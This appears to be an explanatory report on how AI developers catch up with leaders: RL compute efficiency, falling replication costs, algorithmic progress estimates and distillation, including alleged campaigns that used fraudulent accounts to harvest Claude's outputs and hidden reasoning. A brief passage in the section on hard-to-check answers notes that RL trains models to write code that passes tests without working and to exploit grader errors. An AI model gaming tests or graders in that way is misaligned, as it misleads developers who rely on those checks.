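### How little a rollout teaches

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that RL uses compute very inefficiently, because a long attempt ends in a single verdict of right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token.

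By a rough calculation, pretraining supplies about 36,000 times as much information per FLOP as training on 10,000-token rollouts. Producing one such rollout and training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 80,000 per parameter in total, and yields at most one bit. Pretraining takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. At Grok 4's compute budget, the corrected Chinchilla curve gives a loss of about 2.7 bits per token, which the calculation treats as the information supplied.

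But only about 0.07 of those bits are reducible loss, which cuts the ratio to roughly 900. The remaining bits also aren't equally useful. Feedback on whether a program works is directly relevant to the skill the developer wants, while much of what pretraining teaches is not. R1-Zero improved a great deal from RL that took less than 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered.

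Developers can also design tasks that give more feedback, as Wu did with KataGo. Running a program against 50 separate tests can give up to 50 bits of feedback instead of one.

Ord also argued that much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from their longer answers, which users pay for every time. That may be true of a particular model, but the developer can train the next one to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. Public comparisons can't separate the effects of the base model, the training and the answer length, because these often change together.

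Ord's argument becomes stronger as tasks get longer. A rollout of a million tokens takes at least 100 times as much compute as one of 10,000 and may still produce only one pass-or-fail result. A weak model learns even less from that result, because at a success rate of one in 10,000 the average result carries about 0.0015 bits, compared with 0.47 bits at one in ten. Long tasks therefore favour developers with strong models and plenty of chips.

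### Where answers are hard to check

Everything so far depends on being able to check a model's work easily and accurately. Mathematics problems with known answers allow this for the final answer, but a model may reach the right number through a faulty argument. Proof-checking software can verify every step if the model writes its proof in a formal language. Code is checked with tests, and if a program can pass them without doing its job, RL will train the model to write such programs.

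Essays, business plans and historical judgements have no comparable test. Forethought suggests that a developer could have another model grade them after several rounds of editing. The model being trained may then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even where the grader is wrong.

In experimental science, an accurate check may exist but be slow and expensive. By the figures above, generating a 10,000-token attempt with a model that has 100 billion active parameters costs about 0.3 cents. If testing the model's prediction in a laboratory costs $1,000, the check costs more than 300,000 times as much as the attempt. In that case extra chips hardly help, and a follower with good laboratories could keep up with a leader that has far more compute.

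Progress in subjects with checkable answers may carry over to other subjects, but not reliably. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. So a developer that wants a broadly capable model has to find or buy training tasks in many fields.

### AI that does AI research

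Models also help to develop their successors by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.

Speeding up some of these tasks speeds up research as a whole by less. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding is half the work of research and AI makes coding ten times faster, research goes 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's figures on how much code it produces. Kwa presented the result as a personal view, and some colleagues disagree with it.

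Researchers' own estimates are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up their work. In a survey quoted in a forum post by wunan, heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of two times. But in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge the effect. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up in AI research.

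How hard it is to catch up depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the leader's research. If AI doubled the leader's pace, a follower still working at the old pace would fall behind by another year's worth of its own progress every year. If AI raised the leader's pace by only a fifth, the follower would fall behind by about ten weeks of progress a year.

### Whether this favours developers with more compute

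AI research assistance can be expensive when researchers use it heavily. If each researcher used $1,000 of AI per working day, a follower with 300 researchers would pay about $75 million a year, roughly half of what MiniMax spent on all its research compute in the year to September 2025.

The larger effect may be that, as AI does more of the work, a small team of excellent researchers can do less to compensate for a shortage of chips. Suppose research speed is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute for experiments. A follower with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would then work about a third as fast. If AI agents did all the labour and each developer ran them in proportion to its compute, the follower would work only a tenth as fast. The square roots are an assumption. Other positive exponents would change these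 figures, but the follower would still be further behind when AI did the labour.

Revenue adds to the advantage. Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that better models bring in more money, which pays for more compute. A leader can also use a new model for its own research before anyone else has access to it.

A follower can rent a leader's released models or run open-weight ones, so it doesn't have to build its own research assistant first. It gets these models later than the leader does and pays the market price, but it can use them as agents to reproduce published methods, tune its training software and find faults in its cluster. Part of the leader's advantage may also be knowing how to organise such work, which a follower can't rent.

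## Why repeating an old result keeps getting cheaper

KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo at Go with about a fiftieth of the chip time. Language model results have also become cheaper to repeat because chips cost less and methods and training text have improved.

### Repeating GPT-3 and GPT-2

Meta was the first developer to set out to repeat GPT-3 and succeed. Its model, OPT-175B, has the same number of parameters and came out in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Estimates from later that year compare the two projects, with 90% ranges in brackets:

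| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold saving on the final run came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100. Meta used the A100, which cost about as much to rent and could do up to six times as much work. Meta could also build on free software such as Megatron-LM, which divides a model among many GPUs. Chips have improved again since then, and renting enough H100 time to repeat GPT-3's original computation now costs about $0.44 million.

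A follower also needs less compute than the original developer used. Under the original Chinchilla formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would match GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. Under the corrected formula, matching it would take about 60% of the compute.

The price also depends on the follower's skill:

compute budget = FLOP × list price per FLOP × share of list price paid × (total compute / final run) / utilisation

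At Google's 2022 list price, the computation to train GPT-3 would have cost about $0.8 million on A100s running at full speed. A top laboratory that owned its chips might have paid 30% of that price, reached 50% utilisation, and used as much compute on experiments as on the final run, for a total of about $1 million. A team of four with some experience of smaller models might have paid 63% of the list price, reached 30% utilisation, and used four times as much compute on experiments as on the final run, for a total of $8.6 million. A follower could therefore lose more money through inexperience than it saved by using a new generation of chips.

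By September 2022, large companies and well-funded collaborations had built about 13 models comparable to GPT-3. Academic groups, very small companies and volunteers had apparently not built one alone. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried, but its largest model had 20 billion parameters and took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Less than three years later, training runs of that size were common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP.

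The cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, has fallen much further. OpenAI trained it on 32 TPUs for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, beat its combined score on 22 tests with a model trained in 3.04 hours on one server of eight H100s. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying this cost about $73, or 600 times less. On average, the cost fell 2.5-fold each year over seven years.

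Karpathy invites others to improve on his time through his project, nanochat. According to nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*, 8-bit arithmetic and larger batches helped cut the time to 2.76 hours within a week. By June the record was 1.65 hours, according to lzwjava's personal training log, *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026). At the same hourly price, a run that long costs about $40, roughly a thousandth of the original cost.

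These runs match GPT-2's score without copying its design or its training text. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* analyses an earlier run, in which Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. The paper attributes a factor of about 10 in the cost reduction to cheaper chips, and another factor of 3 to needing less arithmetic, thanks to better text and fewer repeated passes over it. The remaining factor of 2 to 2.5 probably came from higher utilisation. The split is rough because OpenAI never published how many passes it made over GPT-2's text.

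The cost fell a further 17-fold in two years, from $672 to $40, on the same type of chip. Some of that drop may not carry over to other models, because contestants can tune a recipe to one model size and one set of tests. Karpathy also used a different test in 2024.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe falling costs with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. The function *f_h* converts the money into FLOP, and *f_a* converts the FLOP into performance *p*:

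p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips raise *f_h* over time, and better methods raise *f_a*. As a result, the investment needed to reach a fixed performance *p* falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed investment *i* also buys more performance over time. This performance effect benefits all investors, including the largest.

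Suppose a leader spends $1 billion to train the first model with some new capability. Suppose also that the cost of repeating that result then falls by three quarters each year, and that everyone's budget stays the same.

| Years later | Cost of repeating the original result | Effective compute that $1 billion buys, compared with the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 time |
| 2 | $63 million | 16 times |
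| 4 | $3.9 million | 256 times |
| 6 | $0.24 million | 4,096 times |

A company with $10 million to spend can reach the capability after 3.3 years, and a university group with $100,000 after 6.6 years. In general, if the leader's budget is *k* times the follower's and costs fall by a factor *g* each year, the wait is ln *k* / ln *g* years. When the company reaches the capability, the leader still has 100 times the company's effective compute, as it did at the start. Many developers can therefore acquire an old capability without getting closer to the leader.

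Pilz and colleagues also consider cases where the simplifying assumptions fail. Leaders increase their budgets over time, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a result that the leader reaches two years from now will cost 12 times as much as today's, so a follower with a fixed budget will wait 1.8 years longer for it than for today's. Leaders also keep many of their methods secret, which lowers the follower's *f_a*. Open-weight models, however, spare the follower the cost of training.

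### When a ceiling lets followers catch up

The leader keeps its advantage only if better performance is still useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute gains almost nothing on that task. A voice-controlled device that only needs to recognise twenty commands also reaches a practical ceiling, where further improvements to its speech model make little difference to users. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect keeps bringing others closer.

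Even then, the leader may keep its customers, for example because its model is part of products they already use. And in direct contests such as financial trading, a tiny advantage can be enough to win.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models are approaching a ceiling of this kind. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts there and increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Because loss falls as a power of effective compute, the gap between them first widens and then closes. It is widest after

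ln(ln *f* / ln *m*) / (α × ln(*f*/*m*)) years

where *f* and *m* are the yearly growth factors of effective compute for the frontier developer and the small one, and α is the exponent of the scaling law. With their figures (*f* = 14, *m* = 3.9 and α = 0.155), the peak comes after 3.3 years, and after ten years the gap is less than half as wide. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the peak would come only after about a decade.

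*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, qualifies this conclusion. It proves that a fixed-budget developer eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit. If a measure has no limit and grows smoothly, the developer catches up only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Very few useful measures grow that slowly.

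The same ability can be limited on one measure and unlimited on another. If a programmer checks a coding agent's work every few hours and cares how often it is right, cheap models will eventually be nearly as good as expensive ones, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. If the programmer cares instead about the longest task the agent can finish reliably, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. Similarly, a model with 99% accuracy scores almost the same on a test as one with 99.9%, but it makes ten times as many mistakes.

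Such a lead could still take a long time to build. If errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, cutting them tenfold takes between 400,000 and 3 million times more compute, depending on which Chinchilla fit is right. A leader whose spending grows 3.5-fold a year would need 10 to 12 years to get that far ahead of a developer with a fixed budget.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency from models that companies have already released. The simplest approach is to choose a score, find the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) does this for many scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) tries the same approach and also fits a statistical model to data on capability, compute and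 date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range from a 2024 study.

| Source | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | | 2 to 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10 times | 2 to 400 times |
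| Scher, median across scores | 16 times | |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

Dario Amodei's own guess in 2025 was about 4 times a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The high figures are the least reliable because they depend on a few pairs of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, over a year. A better explanation for the gap is that xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI. Most statistical models leave out such differences and treat all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Epoch AI reports an argument that this assumption could make one widely used estimate up to nine times too high.

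Comparing models from one company avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used this and other OpenAI models to estimate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. That range seems a safer basis for planning than 16 or 60.

Since 2023, the computing performance that a dollar buys has grown 49% a year after inflation, according to Epoch AI, faster than the 35% it assumed in older calculations. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A follower about to buy a cluster can therefore gain much more by waiting when a new generation of chips is close.

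The two rates multiply. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the cost of a fixed result falls about 4.5-fold a year and reaches a hundredth of its original level after 3.1 years. The same drop takes 5.3 years if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, and 1.7 years if it improves 10-fold. A small developer can be fairly sure that today's frontier will become affordable, but the date is uncertain by several years.

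### What 809 models show about compute and methods

Compute and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate them using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted

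ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Here *y* is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term covers improvements that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's own advantage, and the model term covers the rest. Ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

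Differences in compute explain only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Compute matters far more at the frontier, where it accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the sample, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last part.

The next table compares the change at the frontier with the change in the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. The last five rows give each factor's contribution to ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), with small rounding errors.

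| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The frontier model improved because it used far more compute. The small model kept its score with one-fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and its developer's own methods contributed about equally to that reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Better methods have therefore helped followers repeat a modest result much more than they have helped leaders try to set a new record.

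But the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high. OpenAI has not disclosed it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that works out to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and more than the million-chip run would use. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would contribute about +2.1 instead of +2.9, which is still most of the total. The general finding also holds without the closed models that have compute estimates of this kind.

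The 50-fold saving is also overstated. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what remained on the larger model's outputs, and the comparison doesn't count the compute used to train that larger model. A similar effect may help explain why Microsoft appears to use compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, since its Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written. A follower can achieve such savings only if someone has already trained a stronger model.

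Shared progress, the part every follower can count on, made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, in line with the more cautious estimates above. But in the regression, the whole gain comes before the middle of the sample. The apparent halt after that may be noise, or developers may have begun to keep more of their improvements to themselves.

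The study relies mainly on one test, though a check with mathematics problems gave similar results. It also leaves out reasoning models, because their developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. It therefore can't show how much compute matters now that reinforcement learning takes a large share of training.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The regression assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. An earlier study had found that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations.

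Most innovations helped only a little, usually by less than a factor of two each. Combined, the tested innovations saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate savings. Adding published estimates for untested improvements still left the total below 100.

Two changes turned out to depend on scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If the reducible loss of an old method falls as C^(−a) and that of a new one as C^(−b), then

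compute saved by the new method ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

When *b* is larger than *a*, the saving in compute grows with the size of the run. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The other change was Chinchilla's new balance between parameters and text, which also matters more in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The switch to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's balance for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, made up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

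The exact figures are uncertain. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI has criticized the extrapolation for covering several orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result greatly.

Even a small follower today can also do much larger training runs than the small ones in this study. A cluster of 128 H100s can do 10¹⁶ FLOP in a fifth of a second and 1.3 × 10²² in three days. The follower therefore gets the full benefit of Transformers and of Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data. Newer methods that help only at, say, 10²⁶ FLOP would put it at a disadvantage, because they would benefit the leader and leave the follower's costs almost unchanged.

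Better data may favour followers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that selecting text carefully matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. If so, anyone who downloads a recent public dataset gets much of the available gain.

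This may also explain why Mertens and colleagues found large savings for small models while Gundlach and colleagues found little improvement in small runs. Mertens's group counted everything that raised a test score, including better text and training on other models' outputs, whereas Gundlach's group held the data fixed in their experiments and measured only loss.

Finding new methods is harder for a small developer than using old ones, because small tests can be misleading in pretraining, as they are in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer with 128 GPUs might also discard a method that would have worked well on 100,000. A follower repeating an old result avoids this problem by using published methods.

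## Learning from the leader's models: distillation and open weights

A follower can learn from the leader's finished model as well as from its published methods. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

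### Copying a solution instead of finding it

For reasoning skills, distillation usually has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions that cover the skills it wants.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer discards bad answers, such as wrong results in mathematics or code that fails its tests.
4. The student trains to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as it learned to predict web pages in pretraining.

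A developer that has the teacher's parameters can get more out of each answer. The text shows only the token that the teacher chose, while the parameters also give the probability *P* of every token it could have chosen. The student can then minimise

loss = −Σ P(v) ln Q(v)

where *Q* is the student's own probability and the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. A company that buys answers from a competitor's service normally gets only the text.

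Distillation saves compute because the student doesn't have to find the solutions by trial and error. Generating one attempt takes a third as much compute as training on a solution of the same length, so

cost of finding / cost of copying once = 1 / (3 × success rate)

Distillation saves the most compute on problems that are hard for the student but easy for the teacher. If the student would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, finding a solution itself takes about 3,300 times as much compute as copying the teacher's, compared with only about 3 times as much if it would succeed once in 10.

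### DeepSeek's comparison

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same base model. They used R1 to produce 800,000 samples and trained several open-weight models on them, including Qwen2.5-32B. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), very hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

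| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Each RL step used 512 attempts, so the RL-only model made over five million attempts in total. Distillation went through the 800,000 samples two or three times. If attempts and samples were equally long, RL took about three times as much computation and still produced a much weaker model. Assuming 10,000 tokens per sample, the 128-GPU cluster could do the distillation in about 21 hours, at a rental cost of $5,400.

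Most of the cost came from training the teacher model. DeepSeek spent 142,000 GPU-hours, or $284,000 at $2 an hour, on reinforcement learning for R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero. Creating the samples took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000.

Better RL recipes have since narrowed the gap. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models built on Qwen2.5-32B averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests when trained with an RL recipe called DAPO, 91.4% when distilled from R1 and 85.1% when trained with another RL recipe. But these tests are easy enough that good models get similarly high scores. On AIME 2024, DAPO's developers reported 50%, far below the distilled model's 72.6%.

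### The alleged extraction from Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's response. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven companies and gives counts for five:

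| Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot, developer of Kimi | disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Alibaba, developer of Qwen | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
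| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

The campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba had not yet replied to the newspaper's questions. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's AI development. Anthropic's September report also accused SenseTime.

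OpenAI has made similar accusations, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek say that the base model for R1 learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A model can therefore absorb some of a competitor's output without a deliberate campaign, but this explanation applies only to pretraining.

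In September, a joint cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broader claim that distillation is the "core" of six Chinese companies' AI strategy. The agencies say it saves time and money but don't estimate how much. Their details also need care, because they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, which both came out months before GPT-5. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

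### How much the exchanges could help

MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its student models. Assuming 2,000 tokens each, they contain 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. A model with 10 billion active parameters could train on all of them once in under nine hours on 128 H100s. This is too little data to replace pretraining, but it could supply a large part of the training that follows.

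But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value, because companies also used Claude for other jobs. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which helps with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Over ten days in June, Z.ai made more than three million requests, mostly to clean up data it had already collected.

Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That is plausible given DeepSeek's results with 800,000 samples. But the exchange counts and the attribution of the campaigns to particular companies come from Anthropic, which competes with those companies and supports export controls on China.

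Independent evidence is limited. Denain and Wu mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give it little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

### Where copying reaches its limits

Distillation works better on a stronger base model. Trained on the same 800,000 samples, the smallest Qwen student scored 29% on AIME and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73%. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored slightly lower, at 70%, so size was not the only factor.

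A weak base model can still learn a narrow skill. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but did much worse on science and programming. A follower without a good base model can download one, so this limit matters most to a developer that wants to build everything itself.

The questions a developer asks also limit distillation, because a student can't learn a fact that appears in none of the answers. General ways of reasoning seem to transfer more easily. Anthropic found that students can gain ability even in subjects that the exchanges hardly cover. A follower with many users has a ready supply of realistic questions. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own models' conversations with users to Claude.

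Leaders make copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, explains that this reasoning can contain information left out of the final answer and can help others reproduce a model's abilities. OpenAI had found a campaign, begun in early July, to extract this reasoning. Anthropic says some attempts to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning succeeded. A follower can also do without hidden reasoning by training on R1's visible reasoning or using RL to develop its own.

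Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that newer defences cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, more than MiniMax collected in the campaign disclosed in February. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's sample set. The exchanges that get through may be less useful for training, though.

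Training a student only to imitate its teacher does nothing to make it better than the teacher. All of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on the three tests in the table. But a developer can keep only the teacher's correct solutions, and so obtain training examples even for problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. R1 solved 80% of the AIME problems on average in a single attempt, and 90% at least once in 64 attempts.

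The student can then improve further through its own RL. DeepSeek left this stage out but expected it to help substantially. RL gives the follower a way to surpass the teacher on tasks with checkable answers, but the follower has to do its own search. Guo and colleagues think advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more RL, so distillation doesn't spare a follower those costs once it has caught up.

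### What a follower gets from open weights

Open weights let a follower train a finished model further without paying for pretraining. By DeepSeek's own figures, the final training of DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million in GPU rental, and turning its base model into R1 cost another $294,000, including the work on R1-Zero. A developer that downloaded the base model and knew the method could therefore have built a reasoning model for about 5% of the cost of training V3.

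Much larger models have since become available. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights that month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests in which Kimi K3 beat earlier open-weight models at cyber tasks but remained well behind the best closed models.

A free model of this size is still expensive to change. Training all of K3's parameters, at 16 bytes each, would take about 45 terabytes of fast memory, or at least 560 H100s. The 128-GPU cluster has enough memory to run the model and could train a small set of added parameters, which is often sufficient to adapt a model to a new task.

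Downloading a model's weights doesn't give a follower the training data, the lessons from failed experiments or the cluster used to train it. The follower can improve the downloaded model, but it needs all three to train one with ten times the pretraining compute. It can instead wait for the next release, but then it depends on someone else's decision to publish. The lead in large open-weight releases has already shifted from the US, where Meta pioneered them, to Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba.

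### Published methods, staff and the knowledge that something works

A paper that reports failed experiments as well as a successful recipe can save followers from spending compute on the same failures. Guo and colleagues found that RL brought no meaningful gains on AIME when they started from a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They also tried grading each reasoning step separately and using an AlphaZero-style search through possible answers, but abandoned both.

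Suppose only one of ten approaches works and each costs $10 million to test. A developer that tries them in random order will spend $55 million on average to find the one that works, while a follower that already knows which one it is will spend $10 million.

Knowing only that a result is possible is worth less, but it can justify a large bet that would otherwise look reckless. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that o1 could reason at length, without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published R1 and its method four months later. It had not started from nothing, though. Before o1 came out, it had already used RL to raise a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics to 22% on AIME, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. (That success also shows that the failures with other small models depended on more than size.)

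People also carry know-how between companies. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, bars most agreements that would stop staff from joining a competitor. Employees may not take code or confidential documents with them, but they still remember which kinds of experiments tend to fail. It is hard to measure how much this knowledge helps, and new staff still need enough chips to apply it.

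### How leaders protect their advantage

The surest defence against distillation is to keep a model away from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not generally available. But a model with few users brings in less money for the next training run. A leader can compromise by releasing a strong model later, or by selling a smaller version while using the best one internally.

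An episode in June 2026 showed how disruptive tighter restrictions could be. Citing security concerns, the US government required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, argues that the controls would probably have prevented distillation, but only by keeping out legitimate customers too.

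Uren expects milder measures to achieve little, because ordinary Chinese users also pay for unofficial access to American models, which keeps selling it profitable. Penalties against particular companies might deter them more but would affect trade relations. The US government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, but held back to avoid escalating tensions with China.

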